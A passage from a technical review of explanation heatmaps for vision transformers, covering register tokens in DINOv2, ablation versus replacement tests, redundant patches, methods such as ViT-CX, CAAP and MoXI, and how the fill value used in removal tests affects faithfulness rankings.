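| Model | Parameters | Class token's attention in the last layer | CKA of the patch part with the full output | One-shot accuracy from the patch part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | Mostly on patches | Close to 1 | Better than in the larger models |
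| Base | 86 million | Mostly on patches | Close to 1 | Better than in the larger models |
| Large | 300 million | More on registers | Lower | Poor |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | More on registers | Low, with the register part closer to the full output | Poor |

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) measured the attention shares for the two smaller models on other images. Registers received 17.9% of the class token's last-layer attention in the Small model and 25.6% in the Base model. The heatmap therefore leaves out a sizeable part of the attention even where the patch integration assumption holds.

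In the giant model, the share of class-token attention going to registers varied greatly between images. For some photographs the class token attended mainly to patches, and for others it gave them almost no weight. Anyone using such a map can easily check the share for a given image by adding up the register weights. A large share is a reason to distrust the map. The map can still mislead when the share is small, because the value vectors and the residual connection also affect the output.

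For the one-shot test, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full outputs for one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then tested it on a partial output for another image of each class, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. They concluded from the poor results that the larger models do not extract class information from the last layer's patch tokens. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the classifier had learned only from full outputs. The patch part could contain class information in a form that this classifier couldn't use, and a second classifier trained on the patch parts would reveal it.

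Lappe and Giese also showed one image for which the giant model's attention map looked much cleaner with registers than without. The cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were nearly at right angles. This could be because the patch part was very short compared with the register part, or because the register part cancelled it. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is smaller for other images.

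### Do registers carry information about the image?

Leaving registers out of a heatmap would hardly matter if they held the same content for every image. Earlier research had suggested something like this for high-norm patch tokens, which were extremely similar across images. Lappe and Giese found the same in the giant model's registers, where the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images.

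A few huge entries can produce such a figure on their own. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but it drops to 0 if the first entry is removed. Lappe and Giese found that a few extreme entries dominated the register's vector, and that the normalisation step before attention scaled them down. The remaining entries could therefore carry information about the image.

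This shows that registers can differ between images in useful ways, but not that the class token depends on those differences. The CKA results are better evidence. If the register part were one constant vector, subtracting the column means would remove it, and the patch part would score exactly 1. The patch part scores below 1 in the large and giant models, so their register part must vary between images.

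Even so, the variation may not come from the content of the registers. The giant model's class token attends to them much more in some images than in others, so the register part would vary in length even if the registers were constant. CKA does not distinguish variation in content from variation in attention.

### The residual connection as hidden attention

Removing the registers does not make the patch part the whole output. Lappe and Giese treat the class token as a register in its own right, because it has a place in the sequence from the first layer and can collect information as it goes. The residual connection carries its previous state past the attention step:

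new state = Σ_patches aᵢvᵢ + a_CLS v_CLS + previous state

The class token can use its own earlier content in two ways. It can attend to itself, with a weight that heatmaps normally leave out, and the residual connection adds its previous state to the attention output without an attention weight. The influence of this second path depends on how long the previous state is compared with the attention output. If the patches' contribution has length 1, the heatmap looks the same whether the previous state has length 0.1 or 10, but at 10 the patches barely change the result.

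Lappe and Giese compared these lengths in DINOv2 models without registers. The patch part and the previous state both contributed substantially in the small, base and large models, but the previous state dominated in the giant model.

Length is only a rough guide, since a long vector that is the same for every image doesn't help tell images apart. Lappe and Giese therefore repeated the CKA comparison and found that, in the larger models, the patch part again represented the output poorly.

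They also compared the class token after each layer with its final state. In the three smaller models, the similarity stayed low and jumped at the last layer, as expected if that layer builds the output from patch tokens. In the giant model, the class token approached its final state gradually and was already very close to it before the last layer. The last layer made only small corrections, and its attention map shows where those came from.

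Attention rollout always assigns half the weight to the residual connection. That is probably too little for the giant model's last layer, where the previous state has a much larger norm than the part that comes from the patches.

Lappe and Giese attribute the difference between model sizes to spare capacity, which lets a large model finish combining information before its last layer, while a small model still needs that layer. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of four models that also differ in depth. The giant model has 40 layers and the small one has 12, so each layer of the giant model has a smaller share of the computation to do.

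### A patch can act through a register

Lappe and Giese intervened on last-layer tokens rather than image patches, so their experiment shows which of those tokens the output comes from, but not where in the image the information started.

Suppose the patches on a dog's face pass information to a register in layer 20, and the class token gets it from the register in layer 40. The last-layer heatmap could be dark over the face, and the patch part could be useless for recognizing the dog. Covering the face in the photograph might still destroy the prediction, because the register would no longer receive the information.

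The results therefore give a good reason to expect last-layer maps to disagree with patch removal in large models, but they do not measure that disagreement. Rollout might do better here than raw attention because its matrices include the registers. Its sum over paths therefore includes the path from the face through the register to the class token, though it may still give that path the wrong weight.

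In the small models, the patch part is a good stand-in for the output, but a faithful heatmap has to meet other conditions too. Earlier layers have already mixed information between the patch tokens, so the small models' good results do not show that their heatmaps are faithful to the image.

### Zeroing registers and replacing them

Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers' contents after every layer, then classified the image from the final class token with a linear model. They tested the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 with registers and of its successor, DINOv3. The result depended strongly on how they replaced the contents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

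| New content of the registers | DINOv2 Small | DINOv2 Base | DINOv3 Small | DINOv3 Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 74.5 | 62.0 | 73.3 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 55.2 | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| Average over 5,000 images | 67.0 | 74.5 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| Random noise with matching mean and variance | 67.0 | 74.3 | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 74.7 | 62.0 | 73.4 |

Zeroing the registers lowered accuracy by 18.9 points in the small DINOv2 model and 36.6 points in the small DINOv3 model. Replacing them with registers from other images changed accuracy by at most half a point, so the losses from zeroing are not good evidence that the registers hold essential information about each image.

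The network seems to depend on register-like vectors in those positions, and zeroing removes them. The damage builds up because each layer computes its tokens from the disturbed output of the one before. By the last layer of the small DINOv3 model, zeroing had changed the attention pattern more than a hundred times as much as substituting the average register had. The harm also depends on which tokens are zeroed, since the small models lost at most one point when Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patch tokens instead.

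The replacements did change the networks' internal states, at least in DINOv2. Swapping registers between images left the small model's patch tokens with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 to their original states. In DINOv3 the similarity was 0.998, so the swap changed the states much less, perhaps because the registers hardly differ between images.

Other results suggest that the exact content of a register matters little. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that untrained registers are enough to remove the bright spots. Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to the input of DINOv2's linear classifier and found no clear gain. Accuracy changed from 82.3% to 82.1% for the small model, 85.1% to 84.9% for the base model and 86.6% to 86.7% for the large one. A linear classifier can recognize objects from a register alone,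 but that information apparently overlaps with what the class token already has.

Parodi and colleagues also replaced the class token with either zeros or the average class token. In both cases accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They take this to show that the class token's content, unlike the registers', is specific to each image. However, they also made the replacement after the last layer, where the linear model reads the class token. No classifier could have done better than chance when given the same vector for every image, so the result is little evidence of how the network uses the class token before that point.

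### Consequences for blocking attention to registers

Blocking attention to the registers, as Lappe and Giese did in the last layer, carries a similar risk to zeroing them. It removes any information the registers hold, but also any constant vector they normally contribute, which the classifier may rely on. The same problem arises with the fill value for a removed image patch.

A constant contribution from the registers can distort two of the three measurements. Suppose the registers add (5, 0) to the output for every image, while the patches add (0, 1) for a dog and (0, −1) for a cat. The patches then carry all the information, yet the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output is only 0.20. A low cosine for one image, such as the −0.0092, is therefore weak evidence that the registers carry information. The constant can also distort one-shot accuracy, because the classifier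 learned from outputs that included it. It doesn't affect CKA, which subtracts the mean and would be 1 in this example.

The two studies are consistent. Parodi and colleagues tested small and base models, where Lappe and Giese had also found that the patch part represents the output well. The doubt concerns the large and giant models, where both explanations for the low CKA remain open. Swapping the registers' value vectors between images in the last layer, while keeping each image's attention weights, would distinguish between these explanations. Such swaps, a form of activation patching, are common in research on language models. If the output kept its pattern of similarities after the swap, the registers would be supplying little more than a constant, and the heatmap's omission of them would be less serious.

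Swapping registers between images also tests whether the small and base models need registers to carry information from patches to the class token. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers after every layer, so nothing a patch had written into a register could reach the class token in a later layer. Accuracy stayed the same, so these models do not need that route to classify images. They may still use it when it is available, since the same information could also reach the class token directly.

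### Early content in the class token

A small, informal experiment suggests that the class token's own early content also goes unused. *Lab Note*, a blog post from January 2026, describes swapping class tokens at one chosen layer between images in random batches of 128, then running the rest of the network as usual. In all five Base-size models tested, including DeiT, DINOv2 and CLIP, accuracy hardly changed unless the swap happened in the last few layers.

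Linear classifiers trained on the early class tokens could identify the image's class, with accuracy that rose gradually from layer to layer. But the later layers did not depend on that information, presumably because the class token could collect the necessary information from the patch tokens again.

Some of these models don't classify from the class token alone, so the swap could look harmless only because the classifier has other input. The CLIP model in the experiment classifies from the average of its patch tokens, not from the class token, so its result means little. DINOv2 combines the class token with the average of the patch tokens, and DeiT combines it with a second learned token. For both, with the additional input switched off, a swap in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, which confirms that the swap itself worked.

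The DINOv2 result fits Lappe and Giese's finding that the base model's class token takes its final form only in the last layer. The result may not extend to the giant model, whose class token takes its final form much earlier.

The experiment matters for rollout because rollout always passes some weight through the early class token. If the class token never attends to itself, it keeps half the weight at each layer, so in a 12-layer model (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, of the total weight passes through its state after layer 6. If it gives half its attention to itself, it keeps three quarters of the weight at each layer, and the share rises to 0.75⁶, or about 18%. A 1.6% share would hardly affect the heatmap, but an 18% share could change the order of patches with similar scores.

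This problem should affect gradient-weighted maps less. If the class score barely depends on the class token in early layers, the gradients for its attention weights there should be small, so those weights will contribute little to the map.

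## Redundant patches: when removing one changes nothing

Patches can compensate for one another's removal, just as the patch tokens apparently made up for a swapped class token. If a photograph shows two dogs, a classifier may use both and still output "dog" when an experimenter covers either one. Removing one patch at a time can therefore miss patches that the network uses.

### When either of two patches is enough

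Suppose a class score is 1 if patch A or patch B is present, and 0 if both are missing. Removing either patch alone leaves the score at 1 because the other is still there. But placing either patch alone in a blank image raises the score from 0 to 1. Removal tests whether a patch is necessary for the score, which neither patch is, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient, which both are.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used almost the same example to show that gradients fail too. In their network, the output is the smaller of A + B and 1, and A and B are both 1. Slightly decreasing either input leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero. A gradient-weighted relevance map can be blank for the same reason.

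The Shapley value, which averages a patch's contribution over all joining orders, does give both patches credit. For n patches,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of patches without i, |S| is the number of patches in it, and f(S) is the class score with only those patches visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before i. Two patches have two possible orders. If A joins first, it adds 1 and B adds nothing, and if B joins first, the contributions are the other way round. Each patch therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5.

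Now take an attention map that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

| Test | Result for this map | Result with the two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Single-patch removal | Both drops are 0, so the rank correlation is undefined | The same |
| Most-important-first removal | Scores of 1, 1, 0 | The same |
| Least-important-first removal | Scores of 1, 1, 0 | The same |
| Insertion | Scores of 0, 1, 1 | The same |
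| Shapley values (0.5 each) | A has 0.4 too much, B 0.4 too little | B has 0.4 too much, A 0.4 too little |

Removal and insertion tests cannot show whether the 0.9 belongs to A or to B. The comparison with Shapley values is evidence against the map, but the map may still accurately record where the class token got its information in this image. It is wrong only as a prediction of the effect of removing A.

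Adding a third patch, C, that has no effect on the score makes the cumulative tests more informative.

| Order | Scores during removal | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| A, C, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

A map that ranks B last still gets the best possible insertion score, because A alone is enough. Most-important-first removal penalizes that map, since the score stays at 1 until B is removed. The single-patch drops are zero for all three patches, so they can't separate A and B from C. This is a likely reason single-patch drops did so much worse than attention in the deletion test by Covert and colleagues.

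If the network needs both patches, the results reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the two cases as an OR gate and an AND gate. With an AND gate, removing either patch lowers the score to 0, while inserting either one alone leaves it at 0. The Shapley values are again 0.5 each, so they cannot distinguish two patches that duplicate each other from two that only work together.

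Shapley values also spread credit thinly over large objects. If any one of 40 dog patches were enough for a score of 1, each would have a value of 1/40, or 0.025. A background patch that independently added 0.05 would outrank every dog patch, although the dog as a whole adds twenty times as much to the score. An exact calculation for 196 patches involves 2¹⁹⁶ sets, or about 10⁵⁹, so researchers have to estimate the values.

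Redundancy in real networks is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that take over when another component fails. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for a removal test to detect.

### ViT-CX: scoring groups of patches

In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) score groups of patches instead of single patches. They choose the groups using the patch tokens' contents rather than the class token's attention to them.

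In the Base vision transformer, each patch token after the last attention block is a list of 768 numbers. Taking the number at the same position in every token gives a 14 × 14 grid, so there are 768 grids. Xie and colleagues turn each grid into a soft mask by enlarging it to the size of the image and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. Many masks are nearly identical, so they merge similar ones, leaving 63 on average. They multiply the image by each mask, add a little noise to the darkened areas, and record the class probability, correcting for the effect of the noise. They add noise because a blacked-out object can leave a recognizable silhouette. A picture with the goldfish masked out still scored 0.973 for "goldfish", and adding noise lowered that to 0.005.

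The last step combines the masks into a heatmap. A simple method adds up the scores of the masks covering each pixel, but this fails when many different parts of an image are each enough for the prediction, which Xie and colleagues call causal overdetermination. Nearly every mask then scores close to 1, so a pixel's sum mostly depends on how many masks cover it. A pixel covered by three masks that score 0.90 gets 2.70, while a pixel covered by two masks that score 0.98 gets 1.96. ViT-CX divides each sum by the number of masks covering the pixel, so the pixels get 0.90 and 0.98 (up to a constant factor), and the second pixel ranks higher.

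Scoring groups also helps with redundancy. In the three-patch example, there are seven ways to keep at least one patch. For each patch, averaging the scores of the sets that contain it gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.75 for C. Both duplicates rank above the irrelevant patch, which removing one patch at a time could not achieve.

Xie and colleagues estimate that overdetermination is common, because the average mask score was above 0.9 for 20.95% of ImageNet validation images. The estimate is rough because soft masks dim much of the image without removing it, and a network may recognize a dimmed dog even if no patch is redundant.

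The comparison used 5,000 ImageNet images. The metrics were deletion AUC, insertion AUC, and pointing accuracy, a version of Point-in-Box that uses the top pixel instead of the top patch. Transition Attention Maps (TAM) are similar to GAE but average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Map | ViT-B: deletion / insertion / pointing | DeiT-B: deletion / insertion / pointing |
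|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.251 / 0.517 / 60.9% | 0.406 / 0.642 / 35.7% |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.201 / 0.542 / 77.1% | 0.286 / 0.717 / 70.5% |
| GAE | 0.209 / 0.549 / 70.9% | 0.271 / 0.736 / 70.5% |
| TAM | 0.180 / 0.556 / 77.9% | 0.240 / 0.747 / 75.5% |
| ViT-CX | 0.161 / 0.620 / 86.4% | 0.211 / 0.802 / 86.9% |

ViT-CX beats the attention-based maps on every measure, but only with its coverage correction. Without the correction, its scores on DeiT were 0.303 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, worse than both GAE and TAM.

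Redundancy may also help explain TAM's smaller lead over GAE. In the network that Shrikumar and colleagues describe, when both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Each input's average gradient is therefore 0.5, the same as its Shapley value, but its gradient at the end of the path is 0.

### CAAP: inserting a patch's internal activations

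Activation patching saves a network's internal values (its activations) from one run and inserts some of them into another. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, inserting values from a normal run into a damaged one tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the output, while inserting values from the damaged run into the normal one tests whether the original values were necessary.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use the sufficiency test to make a heatmap. They argue that single-patch deletion underestimates redundant patches, and that inserting a patch's pixels into a blank image loses the context the patch had in the photograph. Their method, CAAP, inserts the patch's tokens instead:

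1. Run the network on the real image and on a plain white one, and save the tokens at every layer.
2. Choose a patch and its eight neighbours. In the white image's run, replace the tokens at those nine positions with the saved ones from the real image, from the first layer to two thirds of the way through the network.
3. Recompute the class token, which can now attend to nine real tokens among blank ones, and continue to the output.
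4. Record the class score as the central patch's importance, and repeat for every patch.

The separate runs can share one pass through the network if each patch has its own copy of the class token. Izadi and colleagues stop two thirds of the way through the network because patches attend mainly to others on the same object up to the middle layers, then mix more with the background. Inserting a single token without its neighbours gave the worst results of the four neighbourhood shapes they tried, as one would expect if some patches are useful only in combination.

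The tests of CAAP covered several sizes of four kinds of vision transformer. The table gives deletion AUC, insertion AUC and pointing accuracy for the Base models on ImageNet, all in percent. Pointing accuracy here uses object outlines instead of boxes.

| Map | ViT | CLIP | DINOv2 | DeiT III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 54.7 / 49.8 / 14.8 | 51.7 / 56.7 / 28.9 | 52.0 / 71.1 / 36.7 | 46.8 / 53.8 / 11.7 |
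| Transformer Attribution | 39.5 / 60.7 / 35.2 | 41.7 / 65.2 / 52.3 | 45.1 / 73.3 / 42.2 | 32.6 / 62.8 / 53.1 |
| TAM | 41.8 / 60.3 / 28.1 | 42.2 / 65.1 / 50.0 | 41.9 / 76.1 / 32.0 | 29.9 / 63.6 / 56.3 |
| ViT-CX | 33.9 / 62.4 / 67.2 | 40.8 / 61.8 / 59.4 | 44.3 / 74.7 / 51.6 | 31.6 / 57.7 / 65.6 |
| CAAP | 32.6 / 64.8 / 65.6 | 32.1 / 67.4 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 76.8 / 57.0 | 26.5 / 61.2 / 87.5 |

CAAP has the best deletion score for every model. It leads these maps on insertion for three models, but Transformer Attribution and TAM both beat it on DeiT III. The pointing scores are less certain. Their standard errors of about 4 points suggest a sample of roughly 130 images, although the paper reports 500.

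The scores aren't comparable with those in the ViT-CX paper. For a Base vision transformer, ViT-CX has nearly the same insertion AUC in both papers (0.620 and 0.624), but its deletion AUC is 0.161 in one and 0.339 in the other. The two teams may have used different model weights or fill values.

A high CAAP score also doesn't prove that the pixels at that position matter. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a component taken from a normal run has already received information from everything before it, so a background token that holds information about the dog could score highly. Large DINOv2 models store image-wide information in background tokens, which might help explain why CAAP's pointing accuracy was only 41% on the Large DINOv2 model, compared with 73% to 83% on the other three Large models. But other methods also did rather badly on that model, and Izadi and colleagues did not test this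 explanation.

### Is it fair to judge CAAP by deletion?

Izadi and colleagues criticize deletion and then use it as evidence for their method. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because they use deletion to evaluate an existing ranking, not to score individual patches. Scoring patches by removing them one at a time fails when they are redundant. When patches are removed cumulatively to test a ranking, all the duplicates are eventually gone, so a map that finds them can score better, as the three-patch example showed.

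Their comparison supports the distinction. They made one map by removing each 3 × 3 block of patches from the image and another by inserting each block's pixels into a blank image, then tested both against CAAP on the Large models. Each table cell gives deletion AUC, then insertion AUC.

| How the map scores each block | ViT | CLIP | DINOv2 | DeiT III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing its pixels | 58.9 / 69.8 | 60.4 / 72.4 | 59.8 / 80.2 | 42.3 / 61.1 |
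| Inserting its pixels | 55.6 / 69.5 | 43.9 / 75.3 | 49.8 / 79.4 | 33.3 / 64.5 |
| Inserting its tokens (CAAP) | 42.7 / 73.4 | 34.4 / 75.9 | 43.1 / 80.1 | 31.6 / 64.8 |

Removal scores ranked patches worst in the deletion test on all four models, even though the scoring and the test both removed pixels. Redundancy among patches would produce this result.

CAAP's advantage over simple pixel insertion also looks smaller in the table than the paper suggests. Izadi and colleagues summarize each method by its insertion AUC minus its deletion AUC, but the differences they print for pixel insertion do not match their AUCs. For CLIP, the AUCs differ by 31.5 points, but the paper gives 14.9. Recalculated from the AUCs, CAAP's lead is 17 points on ViT, 10 on CLIP, 7 on DINOv2 and 2 on DeiT III. On DeiT III, most of the benefit therefore comes from inserting blocks instead of removing them, and little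 comes from using internal activations.

Their other criticism, that editing pixels produces unnatural images, applies just as much to the cumulative deletion used in the evaluation as to single removals. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP has a related problem, since putting nine real tokens in a blank image doesn't produce a normal internal state either. The results are good evidence that CAAP predicts the effect of painting over pixels, but a test that drops tokens might rank the methods differently.

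### Interactions between patches

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, measure redundancy directly. In the simplest case, where no other patches are visible, the interaction between patches i and j is

I(i, j) = f(i and j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(neither)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either patch is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are necessary, so it distinguishes two cases with identical Shapley values.

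For insertion, MoXI starts with the patch that gives the highest class confidence alone, then repeatedly adds whichever patch raises the group's confidence most. To see why this helps, suppose a network adds up the numbers in an image, counting repeated numbers once, and the image contains 3, 3 and 1. The Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so a Shapley ranking adds both 3s first, and the total goes 3, 3, 4. MoXI adds a 3 and then the 1, reaching 4 in two steps.

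For deletion, MoXI repeatedly removes the patch whose absence lowers the model's confidence most. This handles partial redundancy but not a perfect duplicate. In the three-patch example, removing any single patch leaves the score unchanged, so MoXI has no basis for removing A or B before C. It would have to test pairs of patches to find the connection between A and B.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested a Tiny vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. With only 4% of the patches visible, about 8 of 196, accuracy was 90% when the patches were chosen using MoXI, 25% using Shapley values, 4% using attention rollout and 2% using Grad-CAM. With 10% of the patches hidden, accuracy fell to 16% for MoXI but only to about 79% for rollout and Grad-CAM.

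The comparison strongly favours MoXI because it chooses patches by almost the same quantity that the test measures. It also ranks patches separately for insertion and deletion, while rollout, Grad-CAM and the Shapley values use one ranking for both. The Shapley values were estimated from 200 random samples, which may have reduced their accuracy. Eight patches that produce the right label may not be the ones the network relies on in the full photograph. Sumiyasu and colleagues note that the correct class can come first with very low confidence, and that the label may change again as more patches appear.

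MoXI's insertion groups often included background, such as the sea around a duck, while its deletion groups mostly covered the object. The sea may help the network recognize a duck from a few fragments but be unnecessary when the whole duck is visible, and a single heatmap cannot show both.

Sumiyasu and colleagues also damaged patches instead of removing them, starting with the highest-ranked. With ordinary damage such as noise or fog, accuracy fell fastest when they followed MoXI's ranking. With adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to mislead the model), it fell slightly faster when they followed attention rollout's ranking.

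They suspected that the attack had changed rollout's top patches the most, and their measurements confirmed it. The size of the perturbation closely followed rollout's ranking, whereas the patches at the top and bottom of MoXI's ranking were perturbed more than those in the middle. They suggest that rollout reflects the network's internal computation, which the attack exploits, while MoXI uses only the network's outputs.

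The measurements make the faster fall weaker evidence for rollout, because damaging its top patches first introduces more of the attack at the start. The link to internal computation is more speculative but plausible, since the attack follows gradients and rollout agreed fairly well with gradients in the verb experiment. Perturbing every patch by the same amount would show whether rollout's top patches are more vulnerable or just received more of the attack.

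## How the fill value changes the ranking: an audit on wafer maps

Most of the removal tests so far replaced pixels with a fill, and the choice of fill can change which map ranks best. Jia and colleagues examined this in a preprint on semiconductor wafer inspection. Attention rollout on a small vision transformer ranked pixels much better than the usual heatmaps did on three other networks when the fill value was zero, but it came third of four when the fill was a blur.

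### Four networks and one removal test

The images come from WM-811K, a public collection of wafer maps, which show the working and defective chips on a silicon disc. About 173,000 of the maps have labels. Eight labels describe defect patterns, such as a scratch or a ring around the edge, and the ninth, "none", covers about 85% of the labelled maps. Jia and colleagues resized the maps to 64 × 64 pixels, where each pixel is background, a working chip or a defective chip.

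The audit covers four networks, each trained three times with different random starting values. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, an older type than transformers. Swin-Tiny is a transformer with windowed attention and no class token. ViT-Tiny has the standard design, with a class token, 12 layers, three heads and 256 patches of 4 × 4 pixels.

For each trained network, they took 198 test images, 22 from each class, and removed pixels in 20 steps, starting from the top of a map's ranking. They set the removed pixels to zero and recorded the probability of the predicted class. Zero is a natural choice here because it is the background value, so a removed chip looks like the empty space around the wafer.

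The audit also used two methods that don't read attention weights. Grad-CAM takes the features from a late layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score, and adds them up at every position, keeping only positive totals. RISE masks the image at random thousands of times and records the class probability each time. A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

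| Map on ViT-Tiny | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | One |
| Attention rollout | 0.211 | Three |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | Three |
| Random order | 0.480 | One |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | One |

The preprint also gives 0.221 for rollout, which comes from the same single training run as the figures for RISE, random order and Grad-CAM, while 0.211 is the average of all three runs. The difference is unimportant because rollout was clearly better than last-layer attention in every run, scoring between 0.188 and 0.223 compared with 0.340 to 0.401. Both maps beat a random order, so the class token's attention carries information about what this network uses.

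### Does reading the network's own routing help?

To explain these results, Jia and colleagues propose a "native-readout hypothesis", which predicts that a map is more faithful the closer it is to the operations the network uses to reach its decision. Rollout uses the attention weights that carry information to the class token, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance indirectly from gradients. The next table compares the four networks, with one training run each.

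| Network and its usual map | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Usual map, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With zero fill, only rollout is far better than a random order. Its AUC was 0.216 on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's weakness as a classifier doesn't explain rollout's lead. ViT-Tiny has the lowest balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of the four, at 80%, against 90% for the convolutional networks.

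The coarseness of the Grad-CAM maps may explain more of it. For these small images, Swin-Tiny's last layer has only a 2 × 2 grid, and the standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink an image by the same factor. A heatmap enlarged from four cells cannot trace a scratch. On ResNet18, Grad-CAM put almost the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer.

Jia and colleagues tried to rule out coarseness by applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, which has a 16 × 16 grid, and it still did no better than a random order. But this control may not have worked. They used the last transformer layer, and the classifier uses only the class token from that layer's output. If they took the gradients at the output, they would be zero for every patch and the map would be blank. The only Grad-CAM map the preprint shows for ViT-Tiny is blank, and a blank map would rank the pixels arbitrarily.

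The preprint estimates that about 42% of rollout's lead comes from reading attention directly and 52% from combining the layers. The 42% figure depends on the doubtful Grad-CAM control, but the 52% figure depends on the comparison between rollout and last-layer attention, which is sound.

RISE shows a clearer limit of the hypothesis. It doesn't use the network's internals, yet its AUC is about 0.1 on all four networks, better than that of any map in the audit that does use them. Jia and colleagues therefore call native readout a compatibility principle, not a guarantee of the best map. RISE has an advantage in this comparison because it makes its map by darkening pixels to zero, and the test removes pixels the same way. It also needs 4,000 runs of the network per image, while rollout needs one.

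### What a blur leaves behind

When Jia and colleagues replaced the zeros with a blur, the two transformers went from the best scores to the worst. DenseNet121 moved from last to second, so the order did not reverse exactly.

They suggest that a blur can leave a compact defect visible, because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours. The size of the effect is easy to estimate if removed pixels take their values from a blurred copy of the whole wafer. The blur had a standard deviation σ of 3 pixels. At the centre of a round cluster of defects with radius r, the share of the original contrast that survives is

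1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

For a radius of 6 pixels, this is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. On a scratch one pixel wide, only about 13% survives. So the blur removes most of a scratch but leaves the middle of a large cluster mostly intact, while filling with zeros erases both. Because blurring the middle of the cluster barely changes the image, a rollout map that correctly ranks those pixels first gets a poor score.

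The change in ranking is weaker evidence about the maps than it looks, because the preprint gives no random-order baseline for the blur test. When pixels were replaced with zeros, removing them in random order gave an AUC between 0.475 and 0.508 on all four networks, so a lower AUC could be credited to the map. With blurring, ResNet18 may have the lowest AUC only because it reacts more to any blurring, which seems likely because its maps hardly varied from wafer to wafer. Jia and colleagues also didn't blur the pixels that last-layer attention or RISE ranked highest, so the results don't show whether rollout would keep its lead over last-layer attention under blurring.

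### Photographs of damaged objects

Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of objects and materials such as carpet, metal nuts and transistors. They trained each network once to label photographs as good or defective, this time starting from ImageNet weights, and tested the maps on 200 defective items.

The networks swapped ranks again, even though the fill was still zero. Of the usual maps, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best AUC, 0.413, and rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst, 0.770. Last-layer attention on ViT-Tiny was even worse, at 0.857. RISE on ViT-Tiny scored 0.656 with its usual 8 × 8 grid of masks, but 0.989 with a 16 × 16 grid and 0.914 with a 32 × 32 grid, both on only 50 images. Last-layer attention therefore comes last on ViT-Tiny only when RISE uses the 8 × 8 grid.

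Jia and colleagues suggest that attention learned on ImageNet may only partly fit the new task, but they acknowledge that the data cannot separate this from other explanations. Another possibility is that a blanked-out region looks like damage, which would keep the probability of "defective" high whatever the experimenter removed. The insertion scores, which lay between 0.79 and 0.94 for every network and map, fit this idea, as do the mostly high deletion scores. A direct test would be to blank random patches in photographs of undamaged objects and count how many the network then classifies as defective.

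### Retraining after removal

The worry that a network may react to the mask, and not to the loss of what it covers, is older than vision transformers. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that images with missing pixels come from a different distribution than the training images. Their remedy, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), trains new networks on images with the pixels already missing:

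1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace a fixed share of them, from the top of the ranking, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and do the same for other shares of removed pixels.

A random ranking shows how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50 classified ordinary ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy. With a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original loss therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of them.

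In ROAR, the basic gradient maps that Hooker and colleagues tested did no better than a random ranking. Only two variants clearly beat it, and both combined the gradients from several noisy copies of the image.

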